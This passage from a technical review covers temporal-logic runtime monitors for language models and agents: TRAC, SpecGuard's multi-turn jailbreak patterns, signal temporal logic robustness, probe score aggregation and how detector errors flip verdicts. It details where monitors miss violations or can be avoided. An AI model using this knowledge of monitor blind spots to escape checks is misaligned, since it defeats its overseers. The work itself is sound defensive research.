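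| ScienceWorld, a text-based laboratory | Measure something with a thermometer | Go through a door in the step after opening it |

They chose these environments because the rules depend on when things happen. At least 20 of the 27 Trucks rules require the monitor to remember earlier steps. By contrast, Kekatos and colleagues found that the AgentDojo and STAC recordings mostly lacked approvals and timestamps. TextWorld is a weaker test because two of its four rules ("do not drop things" and "do not leave the kitchen") concern single actions.

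The knife rule has a deadline, like formula E, so a monitor can report a violation. Alamdari and colleagues motivate their work with a rule that requires a company to pay every valid invoice eventually. This rule has no deadline and takes the form of D, so TRAC's verdict on it would always be inconclusive.

Several language model agents attempted the tasks with the rules in their prompts. Four kinds of auditor then looked for violations in the same logs:

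- a language model that judges the log from the rules in English
- the same kind of judge with examples of compliance and violation
- a judge with those examples and a perfect list of the true propositions at each step
- TRAC with resets, using a language model only to label the steps

TRAC had the highest F1 score in all three environments over 40 runs. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of violations found. Even with small labelling models, TRAC scored higher than the largest models used as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

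The scoring favours TRAC somewhat, because the reference answers come from the same reset variant with perfect labels. TRAC can lose points only through wrong labels, but a judge can also lose points by interpreting a rule differently from the formula. Resets create one such difference, because the judges were told to treat every action as done even if it broke a rule. For a rule like the payment example, a judge would therefore be right to flag both requests, but the reference would count the second flag as an error.

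The perfect list of propositions did not reliably improve the judges' scores. This suggests that the judges had trouble combining events over time, not just recognising them, although the scoring may explain part of the gap.

The accuracy of the labels varied more between environments than between models:

| Labelling model | Trucks | TextWorld | ScienceWorld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 87% | 98% |
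| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 99% | 99% |

Alamdari and colleagues call language models highly effective labellers. The last two columns support this better than the first. In Trucks, every model got more than a fifth of the labels wrong. A larger model hardly helped, so the errors may come from propositions that are hard to judge from an action alone, such as whether part of the truck is empty. The soundness theorem doesn't apply to any run with labelling errors.

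### Gaps of up to 1,000 steps

One experiment tests temporal reasoning separately from labelling by using generated traces that are trivial to label. Each step is a sentence such as "Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer". The animals, shapes, colours and numbers are random, so a model can't guess what usually comes next. A judge reads the whole trace and decides whether it satisfies a formula. Half of the traces do, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

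The simpler of the two formulas is F(a ∧ X F b), which requires a to occur and b to occur at some later step. The harder one is a tree that branches in two at each of four levels. Each of its 16 paths is a sequence of events, and any one of these sequences satisfies the formula.

On the simple formula, the distance between a and b ranged from 1 to 1,000 steps. Smaller models began to fail at a distance of about 10 and fell almost to chance, while the strongest models remained accurate. On the harder formula, the strongest models also became less accurate as the distance grew, and the smaller ones fell to chance. Accuracy dropped similarly when the judges had to check up to 20 rules at once, or when each step described more objects. Rewriting the rules in more precise English, or adding the LTL formula, did not reliably improve accuracy.

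Progression doesn't have this problem because, after a occurs, the remaining formula is F b whether b comes 10 or 1,000 steps later. TRAC makes no mistakes when the labels are correct, so Alamdari and colleagues did not run it on these traces.

The judges in the audit comparison were models from 2024 and 2025. Far stronger models now exist, and they would probably fail only at longer distances. The judges also had no tools. A model that can run code could write a small monitor for the rule instead of reading 1,000 steps, and the researchers list such monitors as future work.

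### Predicting violations and intervening

In another set of experiments, TRAC tried to prevent violations. At each step, it sampled continuations and estimated, for each rule, the probability of a violation within the next three steps. If the risk passed a threshold, the system used one of the three interventions mentioned earlier, in these forms:

- It drew five outputs and kept the one with the fewest predicted violations.
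- It translated the leftover formula into English, added it to the prompt and told the model to check its compliance.
- It took the next output from a copy of the model whose prompt contained the rules but not the task.

The researchers ran each method 40 times in each environment. For every combination of model and environment, at least one intervention reduced the violation rate, and the agents' task performance did not fall significantly. The size of the reduction varied, so a developer would have to test which intervention suits a given system.

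Even without the monitor, the agents saw all the rules at every step, so any benefit from the added reminder must come from its timing or emphasis. An activation monitor could use the same reminder, because the leftover formula does not depend on how the labels were produced. Prediction would be harder to transfer to single tokens, since three tokens give very little warning.

### Forbidden patterns in conversations

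SpecGuard, by Li and colleagues, looks for jailbreaks that develop over several turns. Each step of its trace is a user message and the model's reply. Of its 15 propositions, six describe the user's message, seven describe the reply and two summarise the history.

The labelling function consists of 52 fixed text matchers, which detect features such as numbered instructions, quantities with units, or phrases of refusal. Six further matchers connect pieces of evidence, for example by linking "continue" to an aim from an earlier turn. None of them has learned parameters. The researchers excluded any proposition that already states a verdict, such as "the reply is unsafe", because a formula over it would only repeat a classifier's decision.

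One of the ten forbidden patterns is

F(aim ∧ X(continue ∧ help))

Here "aim" means that the user pursues a harmful objective, and "continue" means that the user asks the model to go on. "Help" means a reply that has substantive content, includes at least one kind of usable detail, and isn't an effective refusal. Suppose a user states a harmful aim and the model refuses. If the user writes "go on" in the next turn and the model supplies instructions, that second turn completes the pattern.

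SpecGuard does not need "always" or "until" because no pattern requires a condition to hold over more than two neighbouring turns. If the user changes the subject for one turn before writing "go on", the formula above no longer matches, and SpecGuard has to rely on its history propositions.

The automaton for each pattern has only two or three states. A completed pattern stays completed, so the requirement that it never occurs is a safety property. The serving software can hold each reply until the automata have processed it, and block the reply if it would complete a pattern.

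### SpecGuard's detection and false alarms

Li and colleagues compared SpecGuard with four open-weight safety classifiers. The table shows the classifier with the best F1 on each benchmark, which was WildGuard-7B on the English conversations and GuardReasoner-8B on the other two.

| Benchmark | Conversations | Caught by SpecGuard | SpecGuard's false alarms | Caught by best classifier | Classifier's false alarms |
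| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 3,602 | 98.4% | 2.8% | 62.7% | 3.0% |
| SafeDialBench, English | 3,639 | 96.9% | 10.7% | 48.8% | 0.9% |
| SafeMTData | 2,834 | 90.7% | 3.6% | 58.3% | 6.5% |

The classifiers judged each turn on its own, so they could not use earlier turns. SafeDream is a closer competitor because it is a learned detector that carries a safety estimate from turn to turn. Its published results on SafeDialBench are 91.8% detection with 6.6% false alarms, compared with averages of 97.6% and 6.7% for SpecGuard. The two evaluations used different protocols, so the results are only roughly comparable.

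The false-alarm rate on the English conversations is high for everyday use. If one conversation in 100 contained a violation, only about 8% of the alarms would be genuine. But harmless conversations in a safety benchmark may be harder to classify than ordinary ones.

The researchers also kept the propositions fixed and changed only the formulas. They compared the four single-turn patterns with the full set of ten:

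| Benchmark | F1, single-turn patterns | F1, all patterns | Extra correct alarms | Extra false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 0.975 | 0.981 | 25 | 1 |
| SafeDialBench, English | 0.899 | 0.942 | 172 | 14 |
| SafeMTData | 0.877 | 0.939 | 184 | 5 |

This is good evidence that rules connecting several turns find violations that single-turn rules miss, but weaker evidence that checking the order of events helps. A windowed rule like GAVEL's, which fires when "aim", "continue" and "help" all occur within two turns, might have caught nearly the same conversations. Testing such rules on the same labels would take little compute, since SpecGuard's labelling takes only 13.8 milliseconds per turn on an ordinary processor.

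The fixed text patterns are also easier to study and avoid than a trained detector. Li and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could learn from the published rules, though they expect defenders to benefit more. Their proofs about the automata take the extracted propositions as given, so they don't cover extraction errors.

### Witnesses

Every SpecGuard alarm comes with a *witness*, a record containing the broken rule, the turns involved, the propositions that matched, the text behind each one and a digital fingerprint of the trace. A separate check replays the record and rejects it if any part doesn't match.

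In a test on 5,000 random traces, 995 set off an alarm. These produced 1,652 witnesses, since one trace can match several patterns, and every witness replayed correctly. The test confirms that the record agrees with the monitor's decision, but it can't show that a phrase has the same meaning as the proposition it is matched to.

An activation monitor could keep the same kind of record, using token positions and detector scores as evidence. A reviewer would learn less from it, because a score of 0.83 from a payment detector is harder to dispute than a quoted sentence. Storing the text around each token would help, although the activation may reflect much earlier text.

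### TemporalGuard and past-time rules

According to the reference in *SoK*, Cohen and colleagues presented TemporalGuard, the past-time monitor for conversations, at the AI verification conference SAIV in 2026. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which also uses temporal logic, to check an agent's plan before the agent carries it out, describes TemporalGuard similarly.

Past-time operators would let a developer move some of SpecGuard's hidden history into the formula. For example, "the user has stated a harmful aim and has not dropped it since" can be written as ¬dropped S aim. The rule would then show what counts as an active aim, and the labelling function would only have to recognise the two events. The two descriptions of TemporalGuard report no detection or false-alarm rates, so they do not show whether such formulas work better in practice.

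### Robustness

All the monitors so far turn scores into true or false before applying the logic, so payment scores of 0.51 and 0.99 have the same effect. *Signal temporal logic*, or STL, keeps the numbers. Its basic statements compare a signal with a constant, and its operators can have time limits, as in G[0,5] for "always within the next five time units".

The *robustness* of a formula is a number that says by how much a trace satisfies or violates it. These rules define it at step i:

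| Formula | Robustness at step i |
| --- | --- |
| s ≥ τ | sᵢ − τ |
| ¬φ | the robustness of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two values |
| G φ | the smallest value of φ from step i on |
| F φ | the largest value of φ from step i on |

A trace satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. For example, two rules over four steps could both use a threshold of 0.5. The first requires the payment score to stay below the threshold at every step, and the second requires the score for admitting to being an AI to reach the threshold at some step.

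| Step | Payment score | Margin (0.5 − score) | Admission score | Margin (score − 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.4 |

The robustness of the "always" rule is the smallest payment margin, −0.1, so the trace violates the rule. The robustness of the "eventually" rule is the largest admission margin, 0.2, so the trace satisfies it. If both rules are required, the robustness is the smaller of the two values, −0.1.

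Robustness also shows how wrong the scores can be without changing the verdict. If every payment score in the table were wrong by less than 0.1, the trace would still violate the "always" rule. An activation monitor could use robustness to send narrow violations to a slower check and stop the model only after clear ones.

One drawback is that a single token can determine the result, because the rules use the smallest or largest value. Combining two detectors also assumes that their scores are comparable, but a margin of 0.1 may be trivial for one probe and large for another, so a developer would need to put the scores on a common scale first.

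### Confidence during reasoning

In *Confidence over Time*, Mao, Venkat and colleagues (2026) used STL to estimate the probability that a language model's answer is correct, based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens. They divided each answer into segments, such as sentences or reasoning steps, and averaged the token probabilities in each segment, so an answer with n segments became a signal of n confidence values.

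Nobody wrote the formulas by hand. The method starts from templates such as G[a,b](s ≥ μ), "confidence stays at or above μ between steps a and b". It chooses the numbers that best separate correct from incorrect answers, then nests and combines the most useful templates. Some of the resulting formulas describe correct answers and others describe incorrect ones. For each formula, the method converts the robustness ρ into a probability,

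p̂ = σ(αρ + β)

where σ is the same function as in a linear probe, and training determines α and β. Before averaging the results with learned weights, the method replaces p̂ with 1 − p̂ for formulas that describe incorrect answers. A small network adjusts the thresholds and time limits to each question.

The researchers used three models and four sets of questions, covering science, causal reasoning, mathematics and a mix of difficult tasks. The table shows the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the stated confidence and the share of correct answers, so lower values are better.

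| Model | Method | SciQ | CLadder | GAOKAO-Math | BIG-Bench Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | Average token probability | 0.055 | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.339 |
| Qwen3-8B | Temporal formulas | 0.005 | 0.035 | 0.109 | 0.052 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Average token probability | 0.396 | 0.127 | 0.153 | 0.209 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Temporal formulas | 0.048 | 0.018 | 0.131 | 0.039 |
| Llama-3-8B | Average token probability | 0.546 | 0.402 | 0.550 | 0.510 |
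| Llama-3-8B | Temporal formulas | 0.054 | 0.009 | 0.103 | 0.012 |

The temporal formulas beat the simple average in every comparison, but they did not beat every competing method. InternalInspector, which reads the model's internal states, had an error of only 0.060 on mathematics with Gemma. But its results were erratic, and its error on BIG-Bench Hard with the same model was 0.995.

These results are better evidence about calibration than about detecting wrong answers. If 70% of answers are correct, a method that always reports 70% confidence has no calibration error, but it can't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Mao and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.62 in a test of how many formulas to use. Chance is 0.5, so these scores would be a poor basis for an alarm.

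It's also hard to tell how much the temporal part contributed, because the temporal method learned from answers labelled as correct or incorrect, while the simple average used no labels. Rescaling that average with the same labelled answers would give a fairer baseline, but the comparison doesn't include this.

The study found that formulas for incorrect answers were similar across the four sets of questions, while formulas for correct answers differed more. To test reuse with Qwen3, the researchers applied formulas learned on BIG-Bench Hard to CLadder. The calibration error was 0.258 with all the formulas and 0.084 with only those for incorrect answers. Formulas learned on CLadder itself still did better, at 0.057 before any adjustment to individual questions.

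The best thresholds varied a lot between questions, while the best time limits were more stable. If activation detectors behave similarly, a developer might be able to reuse a rule's structure on a new task and recalibrate only its thresholds. The published method would need changes before it could monitor an unfinished answer, because the network that sets the thresholds uses a summary of the whole confidence signal.

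### Distances between embeddings

Embedding Temporal Logic, or ETL, comes from robotics and is the closest of these approaches to reading activations directly. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, the vectors of the example images serve as targets. For a new image with vector z, the monitor computes

δ(z) = the distance from z to the nearest target

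and the proposition is true if δ(z) is at most ε. The engineer can also choose another distance measure, or use the farthest target instead of the nearest.

The robustness of such a proposition is ε − δ(z). In one example, the rule is that the gripper must never hold the object, and ε is 0.409. Over four images, the distances δ(z) are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The robustness falls from 0.082 to 0.035 to 0.006, then becomes negative (about −0.02) in the fourth image, where the robot grasps the object. This decline could have served as a warning one or two images earlier.

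At each step, the ETL monitor outputs only the sign of the robustness for the trace so far. This works well for "always" rules, where a negative sign means the rule has been violated. For "eventually reach the goal", the sign is negative until the robot arrives, so it means "not yet", like the verdict "presumably false" in the four-valued semantics.

The main advantage is that adding a concept requires only a few reference images and a threshold. Conventional monitors for cameras need a detector for each concept, and engineers must extend or retrain the detectors when the rules change. Spatio-temporal Perception Logic, an earlier language for such monitors, can quantify over the individual objects in a scene and describe their positions in two or three dimensions, which a single distance for the whole image can't do.

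Developers could try the same approach with language models by storing activations from several payment requests and measuring how close each new activation is to them. But two activations may be close because their texts share a style or topic. ETL has the same weakness, since the distance between embeddings does not always reflect the distinction a rule needs to make.

### Conformal calibration of a threshold

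ETL uses *conformal prediction* to choose ε, so that the threshold comes with a statistical guarantee. The basic method has four steps:

1. Collect n new images that show the concept and are not among the targets.
2. Compute δ for each image and sort the values from smallest to largest.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, and set ε to the value in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
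4. Treat the concept as present whenever δ(z) is at most ε.

With 99 images and a miss rate of 5%, k is 95, so ε is the 95th smallest distance. If another image showing the concept comes from the same source as these 99, its distance is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it falls within ε at least 95% of the time. This holds regardless of the shape of the distribution or the quality of the encoder.

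The guarantee covers only missed detections. If a bad encoder places images without the concept as close to the targets as images with it, the monitor will raise false alarms on most of them. To limit false alarms instead, the engineer would calibrate on images that do not show the concept and choose a threshold that few of them meet. Which error to limit depends on whether the rule describes a danger or a goal. Missing a danger is usually worse than a false alarm, but wrongly concluding that the robot has reached its goal could end a task too early.

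The guarantee also applies to a single image, not a whole run. Neighbouring images in a video are so similar that 99 of them do not count as 99 independent examples. For a rule of the form "always p", an engineer could instead calibrate on the largest distance from each of 99 acceptable runs. At least 95% of new acceptable runs would then stay within the threshold throughout. The same procedure would work for an activation detector, with one value per conversation.

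*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* compares ETL's verdicts with those of monitors that have access to the true state of the simulated world, such as the positions of objects. It reports strong agreement, including for rules about sequences of events. Language models have no such reference, because people may disagree about whether a model is posing as human in a given sentence, whereas a simulator's state determines whether the gripper holds an object.

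### The effect of the labelling function

The studies differ most in how they obtain the values that the logic receives:

| | One step | Work needed for a new concept | Check on the labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRAC | An agent's action | A description, sometimes with examples | 77% to 99% correct, depending on the environment |
| SpecGuard | A user message and the reply | New text matchers | Through the final verdicts on conversations |
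| Confidence over Time | A sentence or reasoning step | None, since there is only one signal | Through the correctness of the answers |
| Embedding Temporal Logic | A camera image | Reference images and a threshold | Comparison with the simulator's true state |

TRAC's labeller is the most flexible, but it would be too slow to run on every token. Checking GAVEL's 23 concepts on a model that writes 100 tokens a second would require 2,300 separate judgements a second. GAVEL's own detectors are fast enough, but they need training examples for each concept, whereas TRAC's labeller can start from an English sentence.

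The monitors' advantage over model judges on long traces should carry over to activations, because it comes from the logic rather than the text. Once a monitor records a pose, the record is still there 1,000 tokens later. False detections also stay on record, and a longer conversation gives the detectors more chances to produce one.

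## How detector errors change a formula's verdict

The theorems about monitors assume that the set of propositions at every step is correct. Alamdari and colleagues state this condition for TRAC, and no trained detector meets it. A developer can calculate some of the consequences in advance, and they are often worse than one would expect from the detector's per-token error rate.

### False alarms over a long output

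Take the rule G ¬p, "the model never asks for payment", and a model that obeys it. Suppose the payment detector wrongly fires on one token in 1,000, and an error on one token doesn't affect the chance of an error on any other. The monitor raises no alarm only if the detector stays silent at every token, so the probability of a false alarm in n tokens is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

If a detector wrongly fires on one token in 1,000, independently at each token, a formula that forbids the concept throughout an output will raise a false alarm on about 10% of 100-token outputs, 63% of 1,000-token outputs and 99% of 5,000-token outputs. To limit false alarms to 1% of 1,000-token outputs, the detector could wrongly fire on only about one token in 100,000.

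Rules with memory have the same problem even when one of their detectors is perfect. Suppose an honest shop assistant first asks for payment at token 500. Under formula B, G(p → ¬O h), a single false detection of h on any earlier token makes that request a violation. If the detector for h has an error rate of 0.001 per token, 39% of such conversations are wrongly flagged. Because the monitor keeps the bit for O h between replies, the risk grows as the conversation gets longer.

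An obvious remedy is to require three detections in a row:

G ¬(p ∧ Y p ∧ Y Y p)

If errors are independent, the detector is wrong on three given consecutive tokens with probability 0.001³, or one in a billion. A 1,000-token output has 998 places where a three-token run could start, so the chance of a false alarm falls from 63% to about one in a million. Checking for such a run requires the monitor to store only two extra bits.

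Requiring three firings in a row also misses more real events than requiring one. If the detector fires on each token of a real payment request independently with probability 70%, it fires at least once in 97% of three-token requests but three times in a row in only 34%.

### When errors come in runs

Neighbouring tokens share almost all their context, so a detector that is wrong at one token will often be wrong at the next. Suppose the overall error rate is still 0.001, but each false detection has an 80% chance of being followed by another at the next token. False detections then come in bursts averaging five tokens, and these bursts start a fifth as often as independent errors would occur.

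The table compares three alarm conditions over 1,000 tokens. The last column assumes a real request of ten tokens and a detector that fires on each token with probability 0.7.

| Alarm condition | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, errors in bursts | Ten-token requests caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One detection | 63% | 18% | over 99.9% |
| Three detections in a row | 0.0001% | 12% | 86% |
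| Any three detections in ten tokens | 0.004% | 12% | 99.8% |

Bursts make the simple rule look better, because the same number of errors falls into fewer outputs. But bursts raise the false-alarm rate of the three-in-a-row rule from one in a million outputs, the rate calculated by assuming independent errors, to one in eight.

Some errors are caused by the content, and reading a detector at three tokens instead of one would not remove them. For example, a payment detector might fire throughout a short story about a blackmailer. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) found a systematic error in how models keep track of a changing state. In their file-system task, a background job announces that it has toggled a file's lock but not whether the file is now locked. When the models answered without written reasoning, readouts of the lock state became less reliable after a toggle,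 and Qwen3-8B's answers favoured the outdated value. These readouts were the models' own next-word probabilities, not the output of a probe, but a probe for "this person currently consents" could plausibly have the same bias after somebody withdraws consent.

Measuring false alarms on whole outputs is therefore better than calculating them from a token-level rate. The conformal calibration described for Embedding Temporal Logic does this when it takes one value per run.

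### Which errors raise alarms and which hide violations

The effect of a detector error depends on whether the proposition is negated once every negation has been pushed inwards, as in the test for Safety-LTL. In that form, formula B becomes G(¬p ∨ H ¬h), and D becomes G(¬h ∨ F c). With the remaining operators, such as "and", "or", "always", "eventually" and "until", making one part true at more steps can never make a true formula false. An extra detection of an unnegated proposition can therefore only change the verdict from false to true, and an extra detection of a negated one can only change it from true to false.

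| Position of the proposition | A false detection can cause | A missed event can cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negated: h and p in A and B, h in D and E | a false alarm | a hidden violation |
| Not negated: c in C, D and E | a hidden violation or a false report of success | a false alarm or a missing report of success |

False detections of c are easy to overlook because nobody complains about them. Suppose E gives the model 100 tokens to admit that it is an AI, and the model never does. With an error rate of 0.001 per token, there is about a 10% chance of a false detection before the deadline. Under D, the chance is 63% if the reply continues for 1,000 tokens after the last pose.

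Raising the threshold for h or p reduces false alarms but hides more violations, while raising the threshold for c does the reverse. If one rule requires c and another forbids it, the developer can derive two propositions from the same score, each with its own threshold.

A few formulas contain the same proposition in both positions. For example, the operator ↑p, "p has just become true", means p ∧ ¬Y p. On the trace {}, {}, {h, p}, the rule G(↑p → ¬O h) fails at step 3. If the detector falsely reports p at step 2, the start of the request moves to before the pose, and the monitor no longer reports the violation. If the detector misses a token in the middle of a request, it creates a second start and possibly a second alarm. Neither a higher nor a lower threshold is therefore safe for such rules.

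An LTL3 monitor never withdraws a definitive verdict, so a single detector error that triggers one has a permanent effect. If a wrong label at token 40 produced the verdict, correct labels at the next 4,000 tokens can't change it. A missed event is often less final, because a pose usually covers several tokens and detecting any one of them turns on the bit for O h. But a falsely detected admission makes the verdict on C permanently true, and the software may then switch the monitor off.

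A developer can limit this damage by storing the scores as well as the monitor's state. When a reviewer rejects a detection, the software can delete that label and rerun the formula from that token. The developer can also let the memory of a pose expire, but the rule then misses slow frauds, as GAVEL's shorter windows do.

### How much scores move between tokens

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* used probes to predict harmful final responses in seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. When the probe read only the current token, its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. With a threshold of 0.5, a proposition based on such a score could switch between true and false several times in a sentence.

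Probes that combined tokens performed much better than a probe that read only the last one. The average AUROC was 72.0% for the last-token probe, 91.3% for a probe that averaged over tokens and 92.5% for one that kept the maximum in each position of its internal vector. The last-token probe was worse than both alternatives in all 28 combinations of model and training data. But these comparisons can depend on details of the set-up. An earlier conference abstract of *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, covering four models, reported near-random results for averaging.

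The probes predict a future response, so some of the movement may come from tokens that carry little information about how the response will turn out. A detector for something happening at the current token, such as a payment request, might be steadier.

The researchers also tested whether the whole series of scores is more informative than a single pooled score. They trained a small classifier on features of each series, such as its average, trend, time spent at high values and final value. The single score had an AUROC below 70% in 34 of the 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. In those 34, the classifier's AUROC was 21.7 percentage points higher on average. On ToxicChat, where the single score was already strong, the classifier improved on it little or not at all.

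The largest gains are partly due to how poorly the single score performed. For a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on the Aegis safety dataset, the single score's AUROC was 30.7%, meaning it usually ranked harmful cases below harmless ones. The series classifier reached 80.2% after training on other data and 93.3% after training on Aegis. It had no clear advantage when harmless-looking reasoning came before a harmful response. Both methods caught roughly 40% of these cases at a 5% false-alarm rate.

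For harmful responses, the most informative features described where the score settled, such as its last value and the ratio of that value to the maximum. The formula O p discards this information, so it gives the same verdict whether a score stayed at 0.9 or briefly reached 0.9 and fell to 0.1. For wrong mathematical answers, the best features described volatility, such as how often the score crossed its own average, which requires counting rather than a "once" or "always" operator.

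### Sparse autoencoders and time

Sparse autoencoder features can be unsteady for a reason that lies in their training. The training objective is a sum of separate terms, one for each token. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, interpret the penalty in that sum as an assumption about how likely different feature values are, and prove that it amounts to

P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ P(z₁) · P(z₂) · … · P(z_T)

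where zₜ is the list of feature values at token t. The objective thus assumes that the concepts at one token are independent of those at every other. Real activations are very different. Lubana and colleagues found that the activations of the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance of the current one. They also found that activations contain more independent directions of variation later in a text, while the standard objective expects about the same number of active features everywhere.

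If an autoencoder is allowed to use fewer features than the number of directions in which activations vary locally, two almost identical activations can switch on different features. A proposition defined by thresholding one feature could then change from true to false even though the model's state has hardly changed.

Features need not behave independently even under the independence assumption, because the encoder reads activations that already contain context. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) showed that after a standard feature fires, later activations stay aligned with its direction for some time. The alignment lasts longer in real documents than in sequences of sentences from unrelated documents. The feature itself may turn off while the alignment persists.

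Three groups have changed the autoencoder to make use of this:

- Lubana and colleagues split each activation into a part that a learned attention mechanism can predict from earlier tokens and a sparse remainder that contains what is new.
- Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, reserve 20% of the features for high-level meaning. An extra training term rewards these features for being more similar at neighbouring tokens of one text than across different texts.
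- Luo and colleagues let training choose how long each feature lasts.

Bhalla and colleagues tested their version on a sequence that joined a passage by Newton, a genetics question and part of the Bhagavad Gita. Standard features varied almost from token to token, while the new ones followed the changes of subject smoothly. Probes on the new features also identified a text's subject better than probes on standard features. Steady features suit a proposition such as "the conversation is about taxation". For "the model asks for payment", a feature that stays on after the request ends could create false overlaps with later events.

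In the version by Luo and colleagues, feature j has a state hⱼ, which it updates from its current activation aⱼ:

hⱼ(t) = λⱼ hⱼ(t − 1) + (1 − λⱼ) aⱼ(t)

The learned number λⱼ lies between 0 and 0.999. At λⱼ = 0.9, the state halves in about 7 tokens, and at 0.999 it halves in about 690. Most features decayed quickly, and a small group decayed slowly. In a test on prompt injection, where outsiders hide instructions in text that a model reads, the slow features kept the injection detectable over long contexts.

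A slow feature resembles the "once" operator, but it fades and reacts weakly to short events. With λⱼ = 0.99, an activation of 1 that lasts five tokens raises the state to only 0.05. To remember a brief pose, it seems better to detect it with a fast feature and store the bit in the logic.

### Repeated steps and the "next" operator

The formulas with "next" or "previous" count steps, so their meaning depends on what a step is. A tokeniser may encode a common word as one token and split a rare or misspelled one into several, and different models split the same sentence differently. A 100-token deadline therefore covers different amounts of text in different models and languages. GAVEL's detector reads five tokens at a time, so the same deadline would be 20 of its steps.

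One extra step can reverse a verdict. The trace {h}, {}, {}, {c} satisfies E because the admission comes three steps after the pose. If another tokeniser splits a word between them into two tokens, the trace becomes {h}, {}, {}, {}, {c} and violates E.

Formulas built without "next" or "previous" don't have this problem. "Eventually", "always", "until", "once" and "since" depend on which sets occur and in what order, and repeating a set changes neither. Repetition doesn't affect the smaller formulas inside them either, so any combination of these operators is also unaffected. A, B, C and D all give the same verdict however many times a step repeats.

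Flicker causes a similar problem if the software records a new step only when a label changes, as in the code that Havelund and Roşu insert into Java programs. Suppose a pose (h) lasts three tokens and is followed by two tokens with no labels, then the admission (c). The recorded trace is {h}, {}, {c}. If the detector misses the middle token of the pose, the trace becomes {h}, {}, {h}, {}, {c}, and the admission is four steps from the start of the pose instead of two.

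Flicker can still affect formulas that avoid "next", because when the detector misses a token, the label changes instead of repeating. For example, H q ("every token so far has been on topic") fails after a single miss. Smoothing the scores before applying the threshold helps with this.

Deadlines can also refer to units of text that software can find exactly. Let e be true at the end of each paragraph. Then

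G(e → ¬(¬c S (h ∧ ¬c)))

means that no pose may still be waiting for an admission when a paragraph ends. It is a safety property, it tolerates repeated steps, and punctuation and line breaks determine e without a neural network. SpecGuard can use "next" more safely than a token-level monitor because its steps are conversation turns, whose boundaries the chat software knows.

### How deployed probes combine token scores

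Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both had to turn thousands of token scores into one decision. Kramár and colleagues tested probes for requests to carry out cyberattacks. Their hardest test used very long prompts that surrounded the request with computer code. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, but most of the probes had trained only on short ones.

| Probe | How it combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
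| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | Average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear | Maximum of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | Average with learned weights | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention | Highest token value for each set of weights | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Rolling attention | Maximum over ten-token weighted averages | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging hides a short attack, just as it hides a short payment request. Taking the maximum finds it, but every additional token is another chance for a false alarm. The ten-token version, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments, avoids both extremes. If errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 1.2% over 900,000 tokens would correspond to about one error in 70 million tokens, so a rate measured on short texts is a poor guide to the rate on long ones.

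Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's probe for conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It checks the model's output while the model writes, and one flag blocks everything that follows. To prevent a single odd token from doing this, the researchers averaged the raw scores over 16 tokens during training. In use, they replaced this with an exponential moving average, which needs only one stored number:

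eₜ = α sₜ + (1 − α) eₜ₋₁

Kramár and colleagues use α = 0.5 in their moving-average probe. If the scores jump from 0 to 1, this average rises to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 over the next three tokens, so with a threshold of 0.8 it behaves like the rule that requires three detections in a row.

Cunningham and colleagues also changed what the probe learns from early tokens. Their training labels apply to a whole exchange, but two exchanges can start identically even if only one becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the score towards 0.5 throughout the shared opening. They weighted each token's error by exp(z̄ₜ), where z̄ₜ is the smoothed score, and divided by the sum of these weights. Tokens with low scores then hardly count, so the probe can give the opening a low score with little penalty. This makes a token's score much more suitable as an atomic proposition.

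Most of these methods translate into temporal or counting operators:

| Alarm condition | As a formula | What the monitor stores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum score reaches τ | O(s ≥ τ) | 1 bit |
| Some ten-token average reaches τ | O(m ≥ τ), where m is the average of the last ten scores | ten scores and 1 bit |
| Some moving average reaches τ | O(e ≥ τ) | one number and 1 bit |
| At some point, at least three of the last ten labels were true | O(count of p over ten steps ≥ 3) | ten labels and 1 bit |

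The labelling function does the arithmetic in the second and third rows. The count in the last row could be written in plain past-time LTL without arithmetic, by listing all 120 ways of choosing three steps out of ten, but a small counter is far more practical.

Both companies send doubtful cases to a slower check. In Anthropic's latest system, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, which combined its score with that of a text classifier. In a month-long test on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the complete system flagged only 0.05%. A temporal monitor could do the same with its alarms. If a violation of B triggered a closer reading of the pose and the payment request instead of ending the conversation, a mistakenly detected pose would use some extra computation without losing a customer.

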